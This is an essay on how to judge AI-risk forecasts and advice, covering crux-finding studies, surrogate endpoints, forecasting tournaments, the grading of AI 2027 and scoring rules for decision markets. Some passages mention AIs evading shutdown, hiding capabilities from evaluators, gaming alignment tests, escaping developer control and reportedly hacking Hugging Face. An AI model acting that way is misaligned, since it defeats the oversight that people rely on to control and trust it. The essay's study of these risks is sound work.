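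Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held fortnightly video calls in pairs, with one person from each side. They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or below $1 trillion of yearly output, for at least a million years.

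The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six cited how the public and policymakers had begun to respond to AI, so part of the movement came from the news rather than from the sceptics' arguments.

The later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), covers two studies. According to the abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither group changed its long-term estimates. This is roughly accurate, although the concerned group's median fell by a fifth. Participants also preregistered their cruxes, which makes it harder for anyone to decide in 2030 that some other event was the informative one.

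Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the two sides disagree, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments. This evidence is imperfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

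The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and had participants spend about an hour on each of four more. The table gives median answers for some of the questions that resolve by 2030, with the value of information as a share of the value of an oracle.

| Question | Probability: concerned / sceptics | Value: concerned / sceptics |
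| --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0 |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AIs can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
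| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0 |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 0 / 0 |

Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is a poor test because it doesn't specify what would lead the superforecasters of 2030 to change theirs. The two sides also trusted different people. If alignment researchers had changed their minds, the concerned group would have shifted its view a lot and the median sceptic not at all.

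Questions were worth more when chosen for each participant individually. The best question was worth 5.3% of an oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. These figures are probably too high, since the highest of more than thirty rough answers will tend to be an overestimate. Rosenberg and colleagues also resampled their participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

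### A twentieth of the gap

The question that most reduced disagreement between the two sides was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AIs can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and one of the two versions of this question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

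Their headline figure comes from the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

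Averaging these two cases requires a single probability for the finding. Blake gave it 15% and Yael 31.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds works out at about 22%. On the published calculation, the expected gap is 21.48 points, which is 1.2 points or about 5% less than before. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives about 21.7. The published figure appears to apply the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the original 22.7 points.)

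Resolving one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in eight weeks would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. Even that small reduction comes from the case in which evaluators report nothing alarming and the concerned side becomes slightly less concerned. This weakens the test, because evaluators might report nothing alarming either if the abilities were absent or if the AIs had hidden them.

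Some answers would increase disagreement. For the median pair, learning whether the alignment researchers had halved their estimates would widen the gap between them by about 10%. The concerned member would become more worried if the researchers had not done so, which both thought likely, and the sceptic would ignore the result either way.

The effect was small partly because much of the dispute is about what happens after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, so four more years of evidence won't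 do much to settle their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that the sceptics could not expect their forecasts to change much, because someone who assigns a probability of 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. They also acknowledge that better questions may exist.

These conditional forecasts do not translate directly into strategic advice. One question asked about an enforced international agreement to pause AI research for at least six months. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if this happened and about 22% if it did not. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining what else would probably be true in a world with such an agreement. Governments able to enforce a pause might well be managing AI better in other ways, which would have lowered the risk somewhat even without the pause. The gap between 9% and 22% therefore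 combines the effect of the pause with the evidence that governments could enforce one. A laboratory deciding whether to pause on its own needs an estimate of the pause's effect alone.

### Conditional trees

Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered the cruxes one at a time, so their answers don't show how several surprises together would change their views. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method that considers events in combination. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it.

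Suppose the worried forecaster thinks that, if C happens, there is a 25% chance of a second event, D, in which the AI's developer fails to regain control of it for a week. The forecaster would put the risk at 48% if both events happen and at 16% if only C does. The average given C is still 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 16% = 24%. C raises the forecast only because D might follow, so if the developer regains control within a week, the forecaster is no more worried than if C had never happened. Learning whether C and D happen moves the forecast by 7 points on average, compared with 4 for C alone.

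McCaslin and colleagues developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters. They measured each question's value of information for whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average question resolving in 2030 was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is a good reason to prefer questions designed by experts to popular ones, but it doesn't show that the new questions are informative enough to guide a decision, because the popular questions may be so uninformative that even nine times their value is small.

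### Surrogates in medicine and economics

Statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome they cannot yet observe, such as the size of a tumour in place of survival. Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when this is legitimate. His main criterion is that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

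P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Everything the treatment does to the outcome has to show up in the surrogate, so a correlation between the two isn't enough. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two such drugs did suppress them, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (Echt et al., 1991). The drugs also affected the heart in a way that the surrogate, irregular beats, did not capture.

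A laboratory's six-month pause could mislead it in the same way. Scores on alignment tests might rise during the pause because the AIs had become more trustworthy, or because researchers had trained away only the behaviour that the tests detect. The scores would look the same in both cases, but only the first change would make the handover safer.

One early measurement will rarely capture everything, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several. They use older data that include both the early measurements and the long-term outcome to learn how the measurements predict the outcome. They then apply that prediction to the people in a new experiment and compare the treated group with the controls. If people with a job in the first year have historically had a 70% chance of having one in the ninth, compared with 40% for people without, a scheme that raises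 first-year employment by 10 points should raise ninth-year employment by 10 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 3 points. Using data from a Californian job-training programme, they found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate its effect on average employment over nine years.

The calculation depends on Prentice's criterion and on the old relation between early and late results still holding in the new setting. David Rhys Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Wang tested the method in *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects without Long-Term Outcome Data* (2023). They made surrogate estimates for nine long-running randomised trials in development economics without using the final results, then compared them with the actual long-term effects. The surrogate estimates were more precise than direct ones but tended to be too low, as expected if the programmes also helped people in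 ways that the early measurements missed.

Bernard, Lee and Wang could find this bias because the long-term results existed. There are no comparable data on past civilisations that built superintelligence, linking their early test scores to what eventually happened. For an unprecedented outcome, someone has to judge how the early measurement relates to the late result, and that judgment is again P(U|C). The worried forecaster and the sceptic can agree on every measurement and still put this probability at 24% and 0.5%, with no past data to show which is closer to the truth.

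Predictions over shorter periods are easier to check. Researchers could check whether the alignment tests of 2024 predicted how models behaved in real use in 2026, and drop the tests that did not. An adviser whose tests predicted this behavior correctly would deserve more trust about 2028. The increase in trust should be somewhat smaller for claims about the first AI that could get away with a takeover, because the tests may stop predicting behavior at exactly that point.

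### A change of mind in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, recently treated a near-term event as a surrogate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said he had shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

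In a hypothetical example, AI progress in mathematics raises someone's estimate of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 60%, which moves the odds from 0.25 to 1.5. They must therefore think the progress was six times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2030 as it would be otherwise. That is reasonable if skill at mathematics carries over to most other work. It is much less reasonable if mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof and give an AI instant feedback, which it can't do for a research strategy or a treaty.

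People still disagree after the news. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation may be a higher bar than matching the best experts, so the two men's dates are not directly comparable, but they expect different things from the next few years. Events should show fairly soon which of them was closer. Neither date settles what anyone should do, since an adviser who expects superintelligence by 2030 could argue for either an immediate pause or a faster race.

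### Which of the 2030 cruxes has 2026 settled?

One of the institute's questions has in effect been settled. The institute asked whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, a week after Patel's announcement, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must still formally decide whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution, and it seems very likely to decide that they did.

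Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the sceptics, who worried less about AI, expected more of it here. Their median forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, and the concerned group's 10% has a score of 0.81 (lower is better). One question is far too few to rank the two groups.

Judging by the answers both groups gave in 2023, one of the most famous results in mathematics is a weak crux and should hardly change what either group thinks about extinction. The median sceptic put the chance of extinction at 0.12% with the result and 0.10% without it. The median concerned participant gave 20% and about 24%, so a success would make them slightly less worried. These were ten-minute answers about a solution at any time up to 2030, and one that arrives in 2026 may be stronger evidence about the speed of progress than they allowed for.

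The stronger questions remain open. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. That falls short of concluding that AIs can replicate and evade deactivation in the wild. Another crux is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it had shown power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking. OpenAI's agents did hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system. People could argue at length over whether withdrawing one version of a model counts.

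## What a forecasting record says about the forecaster

Near-term predictions are also a test of the person who makes them. An official may have no way to find out whether a treaty would prevent a catastrophe, but can look up how often the adviser recommending it has been right about other things. The official can also check the record of a scenario or computer model that the advice relies on. Even questions that aren't cruxes, such as the future price of hydrogen, can serve this purpose if people who forecast them well also tend to give good advice about AI.

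This works only if skill carries over from events a year or two away to events decades away, and from forecasting events to choosing between courses of action. Suppose two advisers disagree about the treaty, and one has the better record. If skill carries over, that adviser has a 75% chance of being the one who is right about the treaty. If it doesn't, the chance is 50%. An official who gives a probability *t* to skill carrying over should side with the better forecaster with a confidence of

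0.75*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*) = 0.5 + 0.25*t*.

If the official gives each kind of carry-over a 60% chance, independently of the other, *t* is 0.36 and the official's confidence is 59%, only 9 points above a coin toss despite the clearly better record.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the sceptics for the later search for cruxes, was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the near term accurately tend to hold particular views about the long term. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened.

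AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probability that each gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
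| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio for each row. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. They weren't, because language models were improving at many things at once, so anyone who misjudged the general pace would have missed all four. The combined evidence may be little stronger than a single typical ratio, about 3 to 1.

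Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million respectively. Perhaps the superforecasters expected less change in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI. If so, some of their apparent skill in one subject is a general tendency that happened to suit it.

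Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. So a record can usefully show that an adviser belongs among serious forecasters, but most of the people who disagree about AI strategy would probably pass the same test.

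Individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggested that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions hardly distinguish between forecasters. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, and the likelihood ratio between them is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. Advice about transformative AI is also largely about breaks in trends, which these questions mostly did not test.

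### Accuracy and worry

To see whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long term, the organisers sorted people into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. After three years, short-range accuracy was therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe the sceptics or the worried.

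This is limited evidence, because with 169 people, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and luck in the accuracy scores weakens any real correlation. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only 0.1 (0.2 times the square root of a quarter), which is too small to distinguish from chance. The quarter is a hypothetical figure, but the real share may not be high, since there were only 38 questions and the scores were so similar.

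The organisers' correlation also doesn't directly measure what an official wants to know, which is whether forecasting skill carries over to estimates of long-term risk. They compared people's accuracy with the size of their risk estimates, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those estimates are. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3%, skilled forecasters all say between 2% and 4%, and unskilled ones say anything from 0.1% to 30%, half of them too low and half too high. Skill carries over perfectly in this example, but the correlation could still be close to zero because skilled forecasters are typically no more or less worried than unskilled ones. Carry-over would show up as closer agreement among the accurate forecasters.

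I think the tournament supports at most the conclusion that there was no strong relationship, in either direction, between forecasting accuracy and long-term pessimism about AI. It isn't evidence that the best forecasters are relaxed about AI, or that they are alarmed. The experts did better on the AI questions, which someone might argue are the only ones that matter for advice about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were also more pessimistic about AI in the long term. But their better performance was on four closely related questions picked out after the results were in. The pattern also doesn't seem to be stable, because in the 2023 search for cruxes the sceptics gave AI the higher chance of solving a famous mathematical problem.

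The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and some of them should distinguish better between forecasters. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

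### A year of AI forecasts

In a more recent survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to advance fast. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

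| Question for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
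| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were fairly good at forecasting benchmarks but worse at forecasting consequences. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but a good record on benchmarks is less reassuring than it looks because a strategist needs to be right about consequences.

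Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did a little better, but the difference could be chance. Epoch AI suggests why people with different timelines might make similar forecasts. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines because they think the benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI cites this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. Two people who differ only in this way would forecast benchmark results equally well every year, so their accuracy on those questions would never show which of them was right about 2040. They would have to bet on something else, such as how much of a company's work AIs take over.

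### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

There is little direct evidence about long-range forecasting skill, because old forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that many were too vague to judge later. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, the agency that measured the quantity stops doing so. The results of a study of long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

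The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 some precisely worded questions. They estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders over the same periods. Both groups spent about a minute on each country. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

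On nuclear proliferation, experts who had made the subject part of their careers had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts (lower is better). At 10 and 25 years, the experts clearly beat a rule that always predicted no change. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. When they put a country's chance of proliferating above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not just raising alarms.

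On borders, expertise made no significant difference. The experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as for proliferation as the forecast period lengthened. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how often, in randomly drawn pairs of cases, forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. For proliferation 25 years ahead, the figure was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The specialists' lead on proliferation was larger at longer range. For borders, the figure was 0.86 even at five years, the easiest of the border tasks.

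This is encouraging but limited evidence that forecasting skill can extend 25 years ahead. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they favored finding skill by asking easy questions about a placid period of history.

*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that expertise may have helped with proliferation because the subject is so technical. Weapons programmes also take years to build, so a specialist who knew the state of one in 1997 had some idea of where it would be in 2006. Borders are less predictable because one election or coup can change their prospects. If these explanations are right, an AI expert's long-range views deserve more trust on chip factories and power supplies than on which governments will keep to a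 treaty, though advice about a pause usually relies on both.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed about the next 100 years, with the experts at 40% and the others at 42%, so the experts' better record gives no reason to raise or lower the long-range estimate. The tournament left people in much the same position about AI.

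A single event could also have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. For rare disasters, the most reassuring forecasters will usually have the best record until a disaster happens. They recommend logarithmic scores for such questions, because these penalize a very low probability much more heavily if the event occurs. This gives forecasters a better reason to take small risks seriously, but it can't show before the event who was right to be reassuring.

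One check in the study did not require waiting at all. If the risk in each five-year period is *f*, and stays the same, the risk over *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the risk stays constant, someone who gives 10% for five years should give about 41% for 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave a lower long-term figure than their first answer implied, and the proliferation experts came closest to the implied figure. An official could ask an adviser on AI for the same series of numbers and check their consistency that same day. The adviser might fairly reply that the risk from AI will change over time, but would then have to say when it will rise.

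### Grading *AI 2027*

A model of the world can also have its own forecasting record, separate from its makers' other forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario, with many figures, of how AI might develop up to and beyond superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later.

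A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the authors had given a probability of maybe 10% or 20% to the particular goals the scenario's AIs end up with. The authors asked how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, because it makes little sense to ask whether it came true. If the scenario reaches some level six months after publication and the world takes twelve months to reach it, the pace is 50%.

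The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put the overall pace at about 65%. The parts varied a great deal:

- The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
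- The length of coding task that AIs can complete was growing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure compares it with the graph that the authors had originally published, which contained an error.
- The speed-up that AI gives to AI software research was furthest behind, at 17%.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors preferred the category figures, arguing that computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AIs will be. That seems reasonable, and it was the less flattering choice. A milestone that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take 41 months at 58% of the scenario's pace and 29 months at 84%.

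The writer of Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that the 17% figure mattered most, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the team had since decided it had overestimated this speed-up at the start. The line for the revised estimates was lower than the scenario's but had a similar slope. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the team was comparing one of its own guesses with another.

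Other people have graded the scenario too. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged at the end of September 2025 that the mid-2025 predictions, which it noted were the easiest to verify, were about a month behind. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) came from forecasters who had contributed a more sceptical timeline to the original project. It listed parallels, but acknowledged that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were.

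In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" are sidelined or fired in 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both. The match is loose, and readers who look for matches afterward will find some in any story with enough detail.

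In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded some of the scenario's 2026 predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They called the early-2026 section, on the automation of coding, "very on-point". The mid-2026 section was "more of a miss", because it had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a top priority, which apparently had not happened. Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders, close to the six months in the scenario. The scenario's leading company was also secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and Lifland and his colleagues doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was.

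They raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario. A similar measure had been the furthest behind in February. The calculation used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

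In August, the team's own computer model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even on the settings of its most bullish author. The estimate of the speed-up therefore improved the record of the 2025 scenario but damaged that of the model the team had built since.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have moved in both directions. During 2025 they moved later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. These revisions are not a fault, because people who respond to evidence will revise their forecasts, but a fair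 record has to include every dated forecast, not just the closest one.

The forecasters chose the predictions, set the weights and estimated quantities nobody could observe. They also published their spreadsheet and reported their misses, so anyone who distrusts the result can recalculate it. Ideally, somebody without a stake in the scenario would choose the questions and set the weights before the outcomes were known.

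### From pace to advice

A scenario can be right about the pace of AI progress while the advice people draw from it remains untested. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. With such an AI, a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without them. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies are not on track to align such an AI and that China could probably steal its training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

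The scenario's record on the speed of progress does not test either reason. Its record on China is mixed so far and does not settle whether China could steal an AI, although an AI would be easier to steal from companies with worse security than the scenario assumed.

A commenter on Second Thoughts similarly objected that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, AI progresses more or less normally until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first doesn't show that the second will follow. The blog's writer likewise thought that people who expect explosive AI progress and people who expect something slower and messier would make fairly similar predictions until AI was already very strong. Lifland disagreed in part. He expects a good deal of evidence before then, but worries that people won't update on it unless they interpret it carefully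 and run informative experiments. The speed-up that METR estimated is evidence of this kind, because it bears directly on whether AI is accelerating its own development.

People who disagree about a forecast can still agree on much of the advice. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% but still concluded that "We need more time". Mowshowitz argued that a plan should work whether the crucial events come by 2027 or later. If both forecasts would lead to the same decision, an official doesn't need to work out who has the better record before making it.

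A forecasting record is most useful when a decision depends on a date. Suppose a laboratory has to choose between a six-month safety programme and a more thorough one that takes three years. People who have been right about the pace of AI can help it judge whether it has three years, so it should listen to them. But it needs people with a record of predicting the results of safety research to judge whether either programme would make its AIs safer.

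## Scoring advice when the outcome is never seen

A forecasting record covers only events that somebody eventually observes. Much strategic advice is about outcomes that people will observe too late or never, such as what would have happened without a pause. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to reward honest advice in both situations, but their methods rely on conditions that decisions about transformative AI mostly don't meet.

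### When lying improves the score

Suppose a company's board has to choose between options A and B. Its expert believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The board will choose whichever option the expert says is more likely to succeed, then give the expert a Brier score for the forecast about that option. It can't score the other forecast, because it will never see how the rejected option would have turned out.

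If the expert is honest, the board chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert gives A a 0.05 chance, the board chooses B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So the expert scores much better by steering the board away from an option that would probably work and towards one that will probably fail. Nobody will catch the lie, because the board never tries A and the forecast for B was honest.

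The Brier score rewards honest weather forecasts because a forecaster can't change the weather. Here the forecasts determine which result the board will see, and the expert gets the best score if that result is easy to predict. An adviser on AI who was scored this way would have a reason to favour strategies with predictable results, even predictably bad ones.

Markets have the same problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker chooses one, and the forecasts about the others are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only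 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the trader thinks is the worse investment, and the trader can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

In a market on AI strategy, a trader might know that a plan to race is more dangerous than other traders believe. That trader would profit from revealing this only if the government followed the plan.

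### Giving every option a chance

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts about every option if the decision maker always picks an option by a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues, building on results they had first published in 2011, worked out what would be enough. In a market, every option must have some chance of being the one chosen, whatever the forecasts turn out to be. The decision maker must also divide the score by that chance. (With a single expert, there are exceptions for a few special forecasts, which the paper considers unlikely to matter in practice.)

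If the board chooses option *a* with probability *R*(*a*), the expected penalty is the sum over all options of

*R*(*a*) × (expected Brier score for *a*) / *R*(*a*).

The two *R*(*a*) terms cancel, so the expert has the same expected penalty as if the board could try and score every option. The expert can no longer gain by influencing the choice.

Suppose the board chooses the higher-rated option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest expert expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. An expert who gives A 0.05 expects (0.6 − 0.05)² + 0.24 = 0.54 for A and 0.09 for B, or 0.63 in total, so lying nearly doubles the expected penalty. If the board randomised but didn't divide the penalty by the probability of choosing the selected option, lying would still be rewarded, because the liar would expect a penalty of about 0.14 and the honest expert about 0.23.

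The board can make the chance of taking the worse option as small as it likes, but the smaller the chance, the larger the score when it does take that option. Suppose the board takes B only 1% of the time, and the expert forecast a 90% chance that B would succeed. If the board takes B and it fails, the ordinary penalty of 0.81 is divided by 0.01 and becomes 81. The expert has to be able to pay this, and has to believe that the board would take an option it thinks is bad.

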